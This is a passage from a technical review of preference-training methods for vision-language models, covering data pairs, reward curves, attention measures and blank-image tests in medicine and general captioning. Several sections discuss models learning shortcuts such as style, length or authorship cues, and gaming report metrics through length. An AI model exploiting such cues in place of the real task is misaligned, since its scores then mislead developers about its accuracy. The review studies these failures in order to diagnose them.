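Pairs without control of style did worst throughout, which supports the diagnosis. The evidence for using the model's own style is weaker, because that style beat the reference style only on SLAKE's open questions. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues say the two styles hardly differ on VQA-RAD because its answers are short. That would explain a tie, but the reference style won by 4.74 points on VQA-RAD's open questions. The percentages are consistent with a test of 190 open questions, so the gap is about nine answers and could be partly chance.

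It is also unclear what the reference-style pairs contain. In one description, the chosen answer is in the reference's style and the rejected one is in the model's, which is the mismatch diagnosed as the problem. In another, the pairs have a coherent structure. If the first description is right, a style mismatch alone cannot explain why the uncontrolled pairs did so badly.

Preference training can also make answers longer. *CheXalign* (2024) used automatic metrics to choose between chest X-ray reports, and found that some trained models wrote longer reports and that most of the extra text was repetition. The evidence was less clear for CheXagent-2, whose reports had been much shorter than the references before training, so some lengthening may have been an improvement.

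### Which words receive the reward

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues propose a method called FIRE-MPO, and one of their tests asks where a trained model's implicit reward falls within a report. The DPO loss depends only on the sum over tokens, so a large margin doesn't show which words produced it. Comparing words within one report would be misleading, because the reward at each position mixes two things:

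$$h_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the implicit reward at position $t$, $r_t$ is the reward for the token at that position, and $V_t$ is the value of the text before that token. A token can therefore have a high implicit reward because of what it makes possible later in the report.

The test avoids this by comparing models on the same words. Three models, trained with DPO, MMedPO and FIRE-MPO, score the same correct reports from IU-Xray, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. MMedPO is an earlier medical method that weights its training by clinical relevance. A tagging program marks the medical terms in each report, and the model with the highest total log-ratio on those terms wins. The DPO model won on 14.0 per cent of reports, the MMedPO model on 27.0 per cent and the FIRE-MPO model on 59.0 per cent, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance.

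These figures rank the models against one another but do not measure the share of a model's reward that falls on medical words. Suppose the totals on a report's medical terms are 2.0 for DPO, 2.1 for MMedPO and 2.2 for FIRE-MPO, and FIRE-MPO also adds 10 on filler words. FIRE-MPO would win that report even though 82 per cent of its reward went to filler.

A model that has moved further from the reference model can also win on every kind of word, so the researchers ran the same contest on the non-medical words. A method that concentrates its reward on clinical content should win more often than chance on the medical words but not on the non-medical ones. They also tested incorrect reports, where the winner is the model that gives the medical terms the lowest reward. These reports came from the rejected answers in FIRE-MPO's own preference pairs, so that part of the test favours FIRE-MPO.

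### Minimal edits and the regulariser

FIRE-MPO starts each pair from an answer by the model it will train. If the answer is wrong, another language model replaces only the erroneous words, and the corrected version becomes the chosen answer. If the answer is correct, it becomes the chosen answer, and the language model writes a plausible false version to reject. For whole reports, the instructions allow changes to at most two or three words per sentence and forbid simply substituting synonyms. Edits this small can change "right" to "left" but cannot add a finding that the report omitted.

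Preference pairs with minimal differences can be made without editing answers. Yang and colleagues took the HII-DPO pairs described earlier, which diverge at one sentence, from the model's own outputs. They argue that rejecting a full-length answer adds noise, because much of it may be true. Using the model's own outputs leaves no editing traces, but it only works when the model sometimes gets the sentence right.

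FIRE-MPO then rewards only the phrases that differ. If an edit changes four tokens in a 100-token report, the ranking loss includes the probabilities of those four tokens in each version and leaves out the other 96. This focuses the signal but makes it sparse. Training changes parameters that affect the whole report, so the other words can get worse without affecting the ranking loss.

To limit the damage, FIRE-MPO adds a regulariser that compares the model with its reference one token at a time:

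$$\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The first term, the forward divergence, mainly penalises the model for giving low probability to words that were likely under the reference. The second, the reverse divergence, mainly penalises it for giving high probability to words that were unlikely under the reference. If the reference splits its probability evenly between "left" and "right" and training changes the split to 99 to 1, the forward term is 1.61 and the reverse term 0.64. If training instead raises a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1 by lowering that of a near-certain word, the forward term is 0.10 and the reverse term 0.60.

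The researchers removed the terms in turn. The IU-Xray column gives the Green Score, which rates a generated report by its clinical agreement with the reference report:

| Regulariser | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | IU-Xray Green Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 68.14 | 60.31 | 80.70 |
| Forward only | 65.97 | 59.65 | 78.84 |
| Reverse only | 66.35 | 59.65 | 80.98 |
| None | 65.40 | 60.75 | 58.42 |

Removing the whole regulariser lowered the score on the reports by 22.28 points but made little difference on the question sets, as would be expected if sparse rewards do most harm to long texts. Either term alone prevented the collapse, and using only the reverse term gave slightly higher report scores than using both.

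The bottom row's Green Score and its average over the three tests are identical to those of Mask-DPO, an existing method in the paper's main comparison that uses no altered images. If the two are the same run, that run lacked FIRE-MPO's image-based pairs as well as the regulariser. The missing pairs probably don't explain the collapse, because FIRE-MPO without them scored 81.79 on the reports.

How the regulariser works is less certain than the size of its effect. The paper's formula applies it to every token, but the pseudocode applies it only to the edited phrases. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the regulariser worked by limiting how much training changed the model's predictions for the edited words, and did not directly constrain the rest of the report. Report length may also matter. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*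 (2025) warns that models can exploit the Green Score through length. When the same study used another report metric, RadGraph-F1, as a reward, the model produced very short reports.

### Corrections the model finds improbable

Even a light edit can produce an answer that the model is very unlikely to generate. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that this is the main obstacle to learning from corrections. They call an answer on-policy only if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, regardless of who wrote it. By that standard, many human or GPT-4 corrections are off-policy.

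Their argument rests on the penalty in the RLHF objective, which is $\beta$ times the reverse divergence between whole answers. Suppose training moves 10 per cent of the probability to a corrected answer whose log-probability under the reference model is −60. The divergence is then

$$0.1\times(\log 0.1+60)+0.9\times\log 0.9\approx5.7$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the move is worthwhile only if the correction's reward exceeds that of the usual answers by about 5.7, which means 99.7 per cent of raters would prefer the correction. If the reference log-probability were −10, a difference of 0.7 would be enough, and about two in three raters would prefer the correction.

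As the reference probability approaches zero, the divergence goes to infinity, and the researchers conclude that a strictly off-policy answer can never be learned. This conclusion is too strong for real models, which give every text some probability. The required reward grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks, so such answers are hard but not impossible to learn.

Their second argument is that a pair's weight can shrink while the model would still almost never generate the chosen answer, which is the premature satisfaction described earlier.

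Yang, Luo and colleagues sort existing data into three kinds. Some datasets insert errors into good answers, but the model might never have made those errors, so its own errors go uncorrected. Others have an expert correct the model's errors, but the model may be unlikely to generate the corrected answers. Others compare two of the model's own answers, which it is likely to generate but which may contain the same hallucination. The first objection could also apply to the false versions that FIRE-MPO generates when the model is right.

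The remedy, OPA-DPO, makes the corrections more probable before preference training begins. The model writes answers, and GPT-4V corrects them with minimal changes. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the corrected answers and on separate reference answers. The fine-tuned model becomes both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, so the corrections start with a margin of zero and a much higher probability. Adding this fine-tuning stage roughly halved one hallucination rate on AMBER.

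To test the explanation, the researchers measured the average log-probability per token of 200 heavily revised answers. Plain DPO hardly changed it, while OPA-DPO clearly raised it. For the 7B model, the average divergence per token from the original model was 0.039 after plain DPO, 0.276 after OPA-DPO's supervised fine-tuning stage and 0.371 after the full OPA-DPO method. Most of OPA-DPO's divergence therefore came from supervised fine-tuning.

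Besides the penalty, a low learning rate could also explain why plain DPO moved so little. The supervised stage used a peak learning rate 20 times that of the DPO stage, although over fewer steps. Running plain DPO at several higher learning rates would help separate the two explanations. The plot of averages can also hide changes that affect the loss. A rise of 0.05 in log-probability per token would be hard to notice on the plot, but it gives a 100-token answer an implicit reward of 0.5 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

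*HSCR* (2025), a medical study, supports the claim that answers from a stronger model are less probable. It compared rejected answers written by GPT-4o with ones written by LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model. The GPT-4o answers had much lower sampling probabilities, mostly below 0.5. These are presumably averages per token, since a whole caption would almost never have a probability that high.

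OPA-DPO and FIRE-MPO disagree less than their terminology suggests. Replacing one word may lower an answer's log-probability by only a few units, which DPO can overcome, whereas the 200 answers in the OPA-DPO test were heavily revised. In one OPA-DPO example, GPT-4V also proposes a new sentence about Christmas decorations, and some of its feedback is wrong. Added sentences like this could make the chosen answers longer than the rejected ones and bring back the length cue.

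### Choosing pairs with a rubric

On-policy answers can still make poor pairs. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of building pairs from 32 answers per question sampled from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. Outcome-based filtering, which relies on a coarse signal such as whether the final answer is correct, lowered the average score on three tests of diagrams, charts and reasoning from 81.14 to 75.82, while the paper's own method, rDPO, raised it to 82.69.

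In rDPO, several language models write a checklist for each question. Every item has a reference fact, a weight from 1 to 3 and a label as essential or additional. A judge gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every item, and the weighted scores add up to its reward. The chosen answer must satisfy nearly all the essential items, and the rejected answer must clearly fail at least one or partly fail two. This excludes pairs in which a wrong answer is preferred for its style.

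The method still doesn't aim for minimal contrasts. Yu and colleagues require the two rewards to differ by at least 5, and one item can contribute at most 3, so a pair that differs only on left versus right would fail if a single item covers the side. They then select the passing pairs with the largest differences. On their own benchmark this scored 61.01, against 60.76 for random selection and 59.96 for the smallest differences. These small gaps don't prove that large contrasts are better, but they don't support the idea that the smallest contrasts are always best for training. Large contrasts may also bring back a length cue, because an answer that mentions more facts can satisfy more additional items.

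The paper compares rDPO's 61.01 with 52.36 for a "style-constrained baseline", which sounds like a model trained on style-matched pairs. In fact the baseline is the untrained model with a prompt asking for concise answers. Yu and colleagues trained rDPO on answers sampled under the same request for brevity:

| Model | Perception | Understanding | Knowledge | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
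| Untrained | 56.26 | 74.10 | 71.94 | 51.53 | 59.48 |
| Untrained, prompted to be concise | 55.67 | 68.57 | 61.02 | 42.86 | 52.36 |
| rDPO | 62.82 | 77.00 | 71.27 | 51.62 | 61.01 |

The comparison therefore shows that rDPO recovered the loss caused by the request for brevity and then exceeded the untrained model by 1.53 points, but not whether rubric-based pairs beat style-matched ones. Most of that gain is in perception and understanding, which better use of the image would improve, but the scores don't establish the cause.

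In the prompted baseline, asking for shorter answers lowered the average score by 7.12 points without changing any parameters, and the loss was concentrated in knowledge and reasoning. When preference training changes answer length, a change in benchmark score may therefore partly reflect the new style.

Yu and colleagues also trained on off-policy pairs from another family of models. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO, much as in OPA-DPO, gave the lowest loss and the highest reward accuracy. When they instead added a supervised term to DPO, the loss fell quickly, then slowly, then quickly again. They suggest that the model was first resolving differences in formatting. The curves fit this explanation, but using style as a shortcut would also improve loss and reward accuracy, so neither measure can confirm it.

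### Checking the pairs before training

A dataset builder can look for many of these cues without training a vision-language model. The simplest check is to predict that the longer answer is always the chosen one, or always the shorter one if that is more accurate. In RLHF-V, where the chosen answer is longer in 67.8 per cent of pairs, the best margin based on this rule alone would lower the average loss from 0.693 to 0.628. Accuracy near 50 per cent rules out only a simple length cue. In the reward-model experiments described earlier, a text-only model reached 85.5 per cent on the same dataset, so wording predicted the chosen answer far better than length did.

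The next check is therefore a text-only classifier, tested on questions and images absent from its training data. With 1,000 held-out pairs, guessing would usually score between 47 and 53 per cent. A higher score does not always indicate a fault in the pairs, because some claims are implausible whatever the image shows. If the classifier still picks the chosen answer when the question is also hidden, it must be relying on the wording or on general plausibility. Testing it on another dataset also helps to separate the causes, as it did with the reward models.

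Builders should also compare the two sources directly. *Beyond Hallucinations* plotted the features of its chosen and rejected answers before and after the rewriting, and the two groups overlapped only afterwards. Training a classifier to identify each answer's source is a stricter test, because groups that overlap in a plot may still be separable. Builders can use the average log-probability per token under the reference model to check for answers that the model would rarely produce.

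Being able to tell which author wrote a response does little harm if each author's text is chosen about equally often. In FIRE-MPO the edited text is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. If the model was right on 60 per cent of the training questions, the edited text is rejected in 60 per cent of pairs, and detecting edits could lower the loss only from 0.693 to 0.673. In datasets that contain only corrections, the edited text is always chosen, so a detectable trace of editing would identify the chosen response every time.

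After training, a developer can pair correct answers from the two sources and compare their implicit rewards. If one source's answers consistently get higher rewards than equally accurate and complete answers from the other, the model has learned to assign higher rewards to that source's style.

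## Measurements taken during training

Developers can log the implicit rewards, the margin and the reward accuracy with almost no extra computation, because DPO already calculates the log-probabilities behind them. They can use these logs to detect that chosen answers are losing probability or that gradients are shrinking, but not to determine whether the model uses the image.

### Reward curves under ordinary DPO

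*ACPO* (March 2026) plots both rewards for InternVL3-14B, trained with DPO on about 320,000 proprietary pairs. The chosen reward rose at first, started to fall after about step 1,000 and ended near +2. The rejected reward fell to about −25, giving a margin of about 27.

At a reward of +2, the chosen answers had lost part of an earlier gain but were still, on average, more likely than under the reference model. The researchers' description of a collapse in the probability of both answers is therefore too strong for the chosen ones. However, the average would also be +2 if 80 per cent of chosen answers had a reward of +5 and the rest had −10. Logging the share of chosen answers with a negative reward would show whether the average was hiding such losses.

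The same study trained the model with other losses. Its own method, also called ACPO, weakens the push against the rejected answer once the margin reaches a target. Under ACPO, the chosen reward levelled off near +10, with the rejected reward near −20. Another plot shows the chosen reward rising by about 8.5. The two figures should match because every reward starts at zero, so all these values are approximate. DPO-Shift, a variant with a fixed adjustment to the loss, raised the chosen reward about half as much as ACPO did. All three methods ended with margins of roughly 27 to 30, so the margin alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

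### What a margin of 27 means

How much training signal remains at this point depends on whether the plotted rewards include $\beta$, which was 0.1. The paper's formula for the reward includes it. But its explanation of the target margin leaves it out, equating a reward of 0.1 per token with a rise of 0.1 in log-probability, when the formula would require a rise of 1.0. The two readings give very different results:

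| | Rewards include $\beta$ | Rewards leave out $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chosen answer's log-probability | +20 | +2 |
| Change in the rejected answer's log-probability | −250 | −25 |
| Margin in the loss | 27 | 2.7 |
| Weight on the gradient at that margin | 0.000000000002 | 0.063 |

The first reading follows the definition and is more likely. It also implies that long answers dominate the averages, because a 500-token answer can lose 250 log units by losing 0.5 per token, while a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question cannot plausibly lose that much. The curves therefore provide little information about the short answers in the dataset.

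On this reading, a pair with the average margin has practically no effect on training. The model can still change, because the gradient depends on each pair's own weight, not on the weight at the average margin. Suppose 99 pairs have a margin of 27.3 and one has a margin of 0. The average margin is 27, but the average weight is 0.005, and almost all of it comes from that one pair. Any late movement in the chosen reward must then come from the minority of pairs with small or negative margins, whose updates also change the probabilities of other answers. Recording the average weight during training would show how much signal remains, whereas someone looking only at the average margin could conclude that none does.

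The model trained on each of the 320,000 pairs once. At 32 pairs per step, this took 10,000 steps, so the decline began about a tenth of the way through. If the researchers logged the rewards on training batches, as is usual, each value describes pairs that the model had not yet trained on. In that case, memorising individual pairs cannot explain such a large margin, and the model must have learned something that carried over from one pair to the next.

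The model may have learned to use the image better, but the pairs also contained text cues. For captioning tasks, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, and the fine-tuned model from which training started wrote the rejected ones, sometimes without being given the image. In another group of pairs, only the chosen answer followed the requested format. A model can learn to tell chosen from rejected answers in new pairs by their authorship or format, without using the image.

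### Attention to the image

*ACPO* argues that falling chosen rewards make a model rely on its language prior instead of visual evidence, a failure it calls "visual anchor collapse". Reward curves cannot test this because they do not show which answers gained the lost probability, so the paper also measures attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one.

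The researchers added up the attention on image tokens as the finished models wrote their answers. The ACPO model's share was higher than the DPO model's by 4.66 per cent on average and by 13.9 per cent at its peak. A heat map from one example shows the DPO model's attention spreading to the preceding text while the ACPO model's stays on the main subjects. The researchers call this example representative but note that the collapse does not happen in every answer. They do not state how many answers the averages cover.

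These figures compare two trained models, so they do not show that DPO lowered attention to the image. Showing that would require the same measurement on the model before preference training.

Attention to the image also falls as an answer grows, because the answer's own tokens take a share of it. Suppose the input has 1,000 image tokens and 50 question tokens, and the model spreads its attention evenly. The image gets 95 per cent of the attention at the first token of the answer and 65 per cent after 500 tokens, with no change in the model. A fair comparison would have both models score the same text, to rule out differences in length and content.

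Attention is indirect evidence of whether a model is using the image. Earlier layers can copy visual information into the representations of text tokens, so a later layer that attends to text may still be using the image. A model can also attend heavily to an object and still misidentify it. A more direct test is to change the image and measure how the answer probabilities change, as in the experiments with paired pathology slides.

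### Easy and hard pairs

Averages over a whole dataset can also hide differences between pairs. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) divided their pairs by difficulty and tracked the rewards for each group separately. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90 per cent of BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs, and regularly measured the rewards on the other 10 per cent. BPO's rejected answers come from prompting a model with a weakened image or from having a language model insert errors. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds, and the results hardly varied.

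Nobody had labelled the pairs by difficulty, so they estimated it in three ways. The first uses CLIP to score how well each answer matches the image, and the gap $g$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The second uses LLaVA-1.5-7B before preference training, and its gap is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. A large gap in favour of the chosen answer makes a pair easy. To put the two on one scale, the researchers convert each gap to

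$$\hat g=\Phi\left(\frac{g-\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps in the dataset and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair one standard deviation above the mean gets 0.84. The third estimate is a weighted average of the two scores, with more weight on whichever model ranks the chosen answer higher more often.

The LLaVA scores also show that the vision-language reference model started out preferring the rejected answer in about 36 per cent of BPO pairs and 23 per cent of VLFeedback pairs, which makes those pairs "pessimistic" in the sense used earlier. The share was 49 per cent for BPO's captioning pairs, which is close to chance. The problem that Yuan and colleagues measured in text models is therefore common with images too.

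#### How the rewards diverge

Qiu and colleagues split the held-out pairs into four equal groups, about 4,500 pairs each, from easiest to hardest. Throughout training, the harder groups had lower rewards than the easier ones under all three estimates. This agreement makes the result somewhat more credible, because the CLIP and LLaVA scores are almost unrelated to each other.

Every pair begins with a margin of zero, so the easy pairs' larger margins have to come from training. Training moved the model furthest on distinctions that CLIP or the original LLaVA could already make.

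To summarise the divergence, the researchers define the area under the gap:

$$\text{AUG}=\int_0^{T}\big[R_{\text{easiest}}(s)-R_{\text{hardest}}(s)\big]\,ds$$

Here $R$ is the average reward of a group at training step $s$, and $T$ is the last step. If the gap grows steadily from 0 to 2 over 5,000 steps, the AUG is 5,000. DA-DPO had a smaller AUG than ordinary DPO under all three difficulty estimates. DA-DPO multiplies each pair's margin by a factor from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest, so the easy pairs saturate sooner.

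A smaller AUG is not necessarily an improvement, because a model that learned nothing would have an AUG of zero. The measure also depends on $\beta$, which was 0.1 for DPO and 0.2 for DA-DPO in the main experiments, before the extra factor was applied. If the reward analysis used the same values, the two curves reflect different values of $\beta$ as well as different treatment of easy pairs.

Qiu and colleagues call the divergence overfitting. The term normally means results on held-out data get worse, or fall well behind those on the training data. Lower rewards on hard held-out pairs could equally mean the model learns them more slowly, or that some have wrong labels. Length could also contribute. The LLaVA score is a sum over tokens, so a short chosen answer paired with a long rejected one tends to count as easy. If the model learns to be brief, those pairs gain the most reward. CLIP processes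 only the start of a long answer, so it misses errors near the end.

#### What each group teaches

A more direct test is to train on each group separately. The researchers used ordinary DPO on four quarters of the training data and measured hallucination afterwards. Before training, the model's CHAIRs score on Object HalBench was 54.7 per cent, and its coverage on AMBER was 51.0 per cent:

| Training pairs | CHAIRs, % (CLIP split) | Coverage, % (CLIP split) | CHAIRs, % (LLaVA split) | Coverage, % (LLaVA split) |
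|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | 41.3 | 62.0 | 46.7 | 59.1 |
| Second hardest | 43.0 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| Second easiest | 51.0 | 61.1 | 48.3 | 55.5 |
| Easiest quarter | 52.7 | 55.0 | 46.3 | 54.3 |

In the CLIP split, training on the easiest pairs lowered CHAIRs by only 2 points, while training on the hardest lowered it by 13.4. This would be expected if the model can separate the easy pairs without learning any new visual detail. The LLaVA split shows no clear trend. A pair can be easy for LLaVA because its wording is likely, while CLIP compares the text with the picture, so the CLIP score may be a better guide to which pairs help the model learn visual content.

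Qiu and colleagues conclude that the second-hardest quarter of pairs reduces hallucination most, and suggest that the hardest quarter contains mislabelled pairs whose rejected answer is correct. Some of their measures fit the conclusion about the second-hardest quarter, but CHAIRs with the CLIP split does not. Ordinary DPO on the full dataset gave a CHAIRs of 43.3 per cent, and dropping the easiest 10, 25 and 50 per cent of pairs gave 39.0, 38.3 and 42.7 per cent. Many easy pairs therefore seem to be dispensable, but discarding half the data removes useful pairs as well.

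### Entropy and log-probability probes

Reward curves cover only the two answers in a pair. Developers can see where the rest of the probability goes by tracking the model's whole next-token distribution on a fixed set of examples. Zhang and colleagues did this with 1,000 COCO images in their study of learning dynamics, where they tested cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO). This two-stage method first modifies supervised fine-tuning, then weakens the push against rejected answers that have become improbable.

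Their entropy curves come from the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens. During standard fine-tuning on about 85,000 examples, training loss fell quickly and entropy dropped sharply. The modified version kept entropy higher, with a slightly higher loss. The curves compare two kinds of supervised training, so they are not evidence about DPO. But they do mean that a model's predictions may already be concentrated on a few tokens before preference training begins, so a developer should record entropy at that point.

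The cause of the difference is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues say that the modified loss stops wrong answers from becoming too unlikely, but the formula has the opposite effect because it penalises wrong answers that are too likely.

#### Before and after DPO

For the second stage, they trained on 10,000 simple captioning examples and compared the model's predictions before and after. One measure was the total variation distance between the two distributions over tokens:

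$$\text{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_x\big|p_{\text{after}}(x)-p_{\text{before}}(x)\big|$$

A value of 0.45 means that 45 per cent of the probability has moved from some tokens to others. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy:

| Measure | After DPO | After CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | about 0.45 | about 0.15 |
| Probability of the top token in example predictions | often above 80% | about 50–60% |
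| Calibration error | about 0.25 | 0.08–0.10 |

Ordinary DPO concentrated probability on the top token, as the squeezing effect predicts. Preference training is supposed to change the model, and the top token may be correct, so neither a large shift nor a confident prediction is a fault in itself. The rise in calibration error from about 0.12 to 0.25 under DPO is stronger evidence of a fault, because it means that confidence grew faster than accuracy. However, if the researchers counted a token as correct only when it matched the reference caption, some of the measured error would come from acceptable alternative wordings.

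The training examples were deliberately simple, which makes the effect easier to produce. A method that weakens the push against rejected answers will also shift the distribution less. None of the three measures depends on whether the model used the image, and a model could become overconfident while reading the image or while guessing from what such scenes usually contain.

#### Signed and unsigned changes

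Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking changes in the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers, both to decide when to stop training and to diagnose failures. The probe they published records the squared size of these changes, which stayed roughly constant during CW-DPO training. A rise of 2 and a fall of 2 both count as 4, so detecting a fall in the probability of chosen answers requires recording the sign of each change as well.

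Another of their probes shows whether probabilities rise or fall, but only for wrong answers. For three images, they wrote easy, medium and hard wrong captions and recorded the cooling weight of each during training. With the default settings, this weight is $\sigma(\bar\ell+3)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the caption's average log-probability per token. The weight is 0.88 when $\bar\ell$ is −1 and 0.05 when it is −6, so a falling weight means a falling probability. The weight fell first for the easy captions, then for the medium ones, and stayed high for much longer for the hard ones. This matches the order that Qiu and colleagues found, though three images are too few to show how general it is.

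The same appendix reports that the model's predictions became more concentrated throughout CW-DPO training. The method may still limit the squeezing.

### The falling share of useful GRPO groups

In GRPO, the quantity to log is the share of groups with non-zero advantages. The VL-Rethinker paper (Wang et al., April 2025) reported that, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the share of examples with non-zero advantage fell from about 40 per cent to below 20 per cent within 256 gradient steps, so fewer answers in each batch were useful for training.

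The decline is unlikely to come from memorised questions. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question, so 256 steps with batches of 512 answers cover about 16,400 questions, fewer than the 38,870 in their initial collection. If this run used the same settings and did not repeat questions, the model was becoming more consistent on questions it had never trained on.

The share of useful groups, those with both correct and wrong answers, falls when more groups are either all correct or all wrong. A 20-point fall probably means the model has improved if more groups are all correct, but it means the model has become consistent in its mistakes if more are all wrong. Logging the two shares separately would show which has happened. The model may still be using a shortcut when a group is all correct. A developer can check for this by sampling answers to the same question with a blank image,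 since the model did not need the picture if the answers are still all correct.

Recovering the lost signal appears to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues stored answers with non-zero advantages and reused them to fill the gaps in later batches, favouring those with large advantages. This raised a 7B model's accuracy by 1.5 to 3.8 points over plain GRPO on all five tests in their comparison. Removing the zero-advantage groups without replaying stored answers helped on four tests and hurt on one. Replay also changes which questions the model trains on most, so the gain may not come entirely from having more answers with non-zero advantages.

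*Skywork R1V2* (Chris, Wei and colleagues, April 2025) reports a similar decline, from about 60 per cent to under 40 per cent in later training. The model joins a vision encoder to the language model QwQ-32B and goes through a form of preference training before GRPO.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the rewards differ. VL-Rethinker's reward is 1 or 0. Skywork R1V2 adds a reward model's score and a format reward to the correctness reward. If the reward model's score varies continuously, eight correct answers would almost never get identical totals, so few groups would have exactly zero advantage. Skywork R1V2's reported share may therefore be based on correctness alone.

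With a combined reward, a non-zero advantage is also a weaker sign of useful training. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but the reward model gives four of them 0.50 and four 0.52. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as in a group with four wrong and four correct answers. If the reward model prefers a certain style, as those tested by Li and colleagues often seemed to, training reinforces that style as strongly as it would reinforce correctness. A developer who combines rewards should log how much of the reward variation within each group comes from correctness.

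Chris and colleagues also observed that an overly strong reinforcement signal can increase visual hallucination. They suspect that stronger visual reasoning leads the model to fill in details between the things it sees. A high share of useful groups therefore does not guarantee that descriptions remain accurate.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Besides the usual curves, a DPO log needs the average gradient weight, the signed reward of the chosen answers, and the share of those rewards that are negative. It also needs the trained model's own log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers, without subtracting the reference. This gap shows whether the model still favours the rejected answer in a pair with a large margin. It works best when the two answers have similar lengths, and grading newly sampled answers is more reliable when the lengths are very different.

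Developers need to run the image-swap test described earlier on held-out pairs to find out whether the model uses the image. In the X-ray example, a margin of 4 in favour of "left" should turn negative when the scan is replaced with a real one that shows the opacity in the right lung.

Several of the outcomes below can occur in one run, so developers should apply the tests to groups of similar pairs as well as to the whole dataset:

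| Outcome | What the training log shows | Held-out test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Task learned | Margin and reward accuracy rise | The preference reverses when a new image makes the other answer correct, and sampled answers are more accurate |
| Shortcut learned | Margin and reward accuracy rise in the same way | The margin barely changes when the image is swapped or removed |
| Gradient gone while the model is wrong | The weight is near zero, but the rejected answer still has the higher log-probability | Sampled answers repeat the original error |
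| Chosen answers losing probability | The chosen reward falls while the margin grows; below zero, the answer is less likely than before training | Correct answers lose log-probability on new pairs, and grading sampled answers shows whether worse ones have replaced them |

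## Tests of trained models in medicine, video and safety

Removing or swapping the image shows whether a finished model uses it, but not which stage of training caused a fault. To find out whether preference training caused it, a tester must run the same test on the model saved before that stage.

Testing a model only after preference training does not show how that training changed its use of images. Suppose the trained model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly with the images and 55 per cent without them, so the images add 5 points. If it scored 50 and 40 per cent before preference training, the training halved the images' contribution from 10 points to 5 while raising accuracy. If it previously scored 50 per cent both with and without the images, preference training taught it to use them.

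### Pathology slides with the tissue removed

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Pair-DPO, tested 17 models on CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph-node slides from women with breast cancer. They asked each model the same question about metastasis (the spread of the cancer) for 129 slides. Each time, they gave the model a blank image, the whole slide, or only the region that human annotators had marked as the lesion. A model that uses the tissue shown in the image should do better with the whole slide than with the blank image, and better still with only the lesion.

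Most of the models gave identical predictions in all three conditions, including the one with the tissue removed, so they were not using the tissue. A model given a whole slide might overlook a small metastasis among thousands of image tiles, but that cannot explain why its predictions stayed the same when it received the lesion itself. The small sample cannot explain the result either. At an accuracy near 60 per cent, 129 slides leave a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test could miss a modest gain in accuracy, but sampling error would not make a model give the same answer for each slide with and without the tissue.

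The models that failed included ordinary instruction-tuned models, whole-slide models, models trained with reinforcement learning and multi-step systems, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause. The test did not include versions of the reinforcement-learning models from before that training.

### CleanSlide and evidence-weighted accuracy

CAMELYON16 covers a single finding, so the same researchers built a broader benchmark. CleanSlide has 148,654 four-option questions about 9,985 slides from 32 cancer types, all taken from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. The training, validation and test sets share no patients or contributing institutions, so a model trained on CleanSlide cannot do well on the test by recognising a patient or a hospital's staining style.

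The wording of a question can also give away its answer. One question asked for the grade of a lung tumour "showing moderate differentiation", which already points to grade 2. A language model reworded 12,534 questions of this kind and evened out the options in 25,496 questions whose correct option was the longest. A text-only model still answers 41 per cent of the questions correctly, against 25 per cent for guessing. Zhang and colleagues keep these questions but score models at three levels of screening:

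| Level | Questions it keeps | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A | The whole test set | 28,923 |
| B | Those that three general vision-language models get wrong by vote when they see only the text | 13,717 |
| C | Of these, the ones that all seven models in a larger panel get wrong without the slide | 2,501 |

Evidence-weighted accuracy (EWA) combines two scores on level B. The blind score $a_{\text{blind}}$ is the accuracy with a blank input, and $a_{\text{image}}$ is the accuracy with the slide:

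$$\text{EWA}=a_{\text{image}}\times\max\left(0,\ \frac{a_{\text{image}}-a_{\text{blind}}}{1-a_{\text{blind}}}\right)$$

SlideChat, a model that takes whole slides as input, scores 0.4472 with the slide and 0.4101 without it. The slide adds 0.0371, which is 6.3 per cent of the 0.5899 that the model gets wrong without it. Multiplying the unrounded share by 0.4472 gives 2.81 per cent.

EWA is not a number of accuracy points gained. The model trained with Pair-DPO has an EWA of 15.29, but the slides raise its accuracy by 9.59 points, from 57.76 to 67.35 per cent. The formula also gives zero both to a model that the slide doesn't help and to one that it misleads, so it is best to read EWA next to the two scores behind it:

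| Model | Reinforcement learning | With slide, % | Blind, % | Difference, points | EWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-LLaVA | no | 46.62 | 43.44 | +3.18 | 2.62 |
| SlideChat | no | 44.72 | 41.01 | +3.71 | 2.81 |
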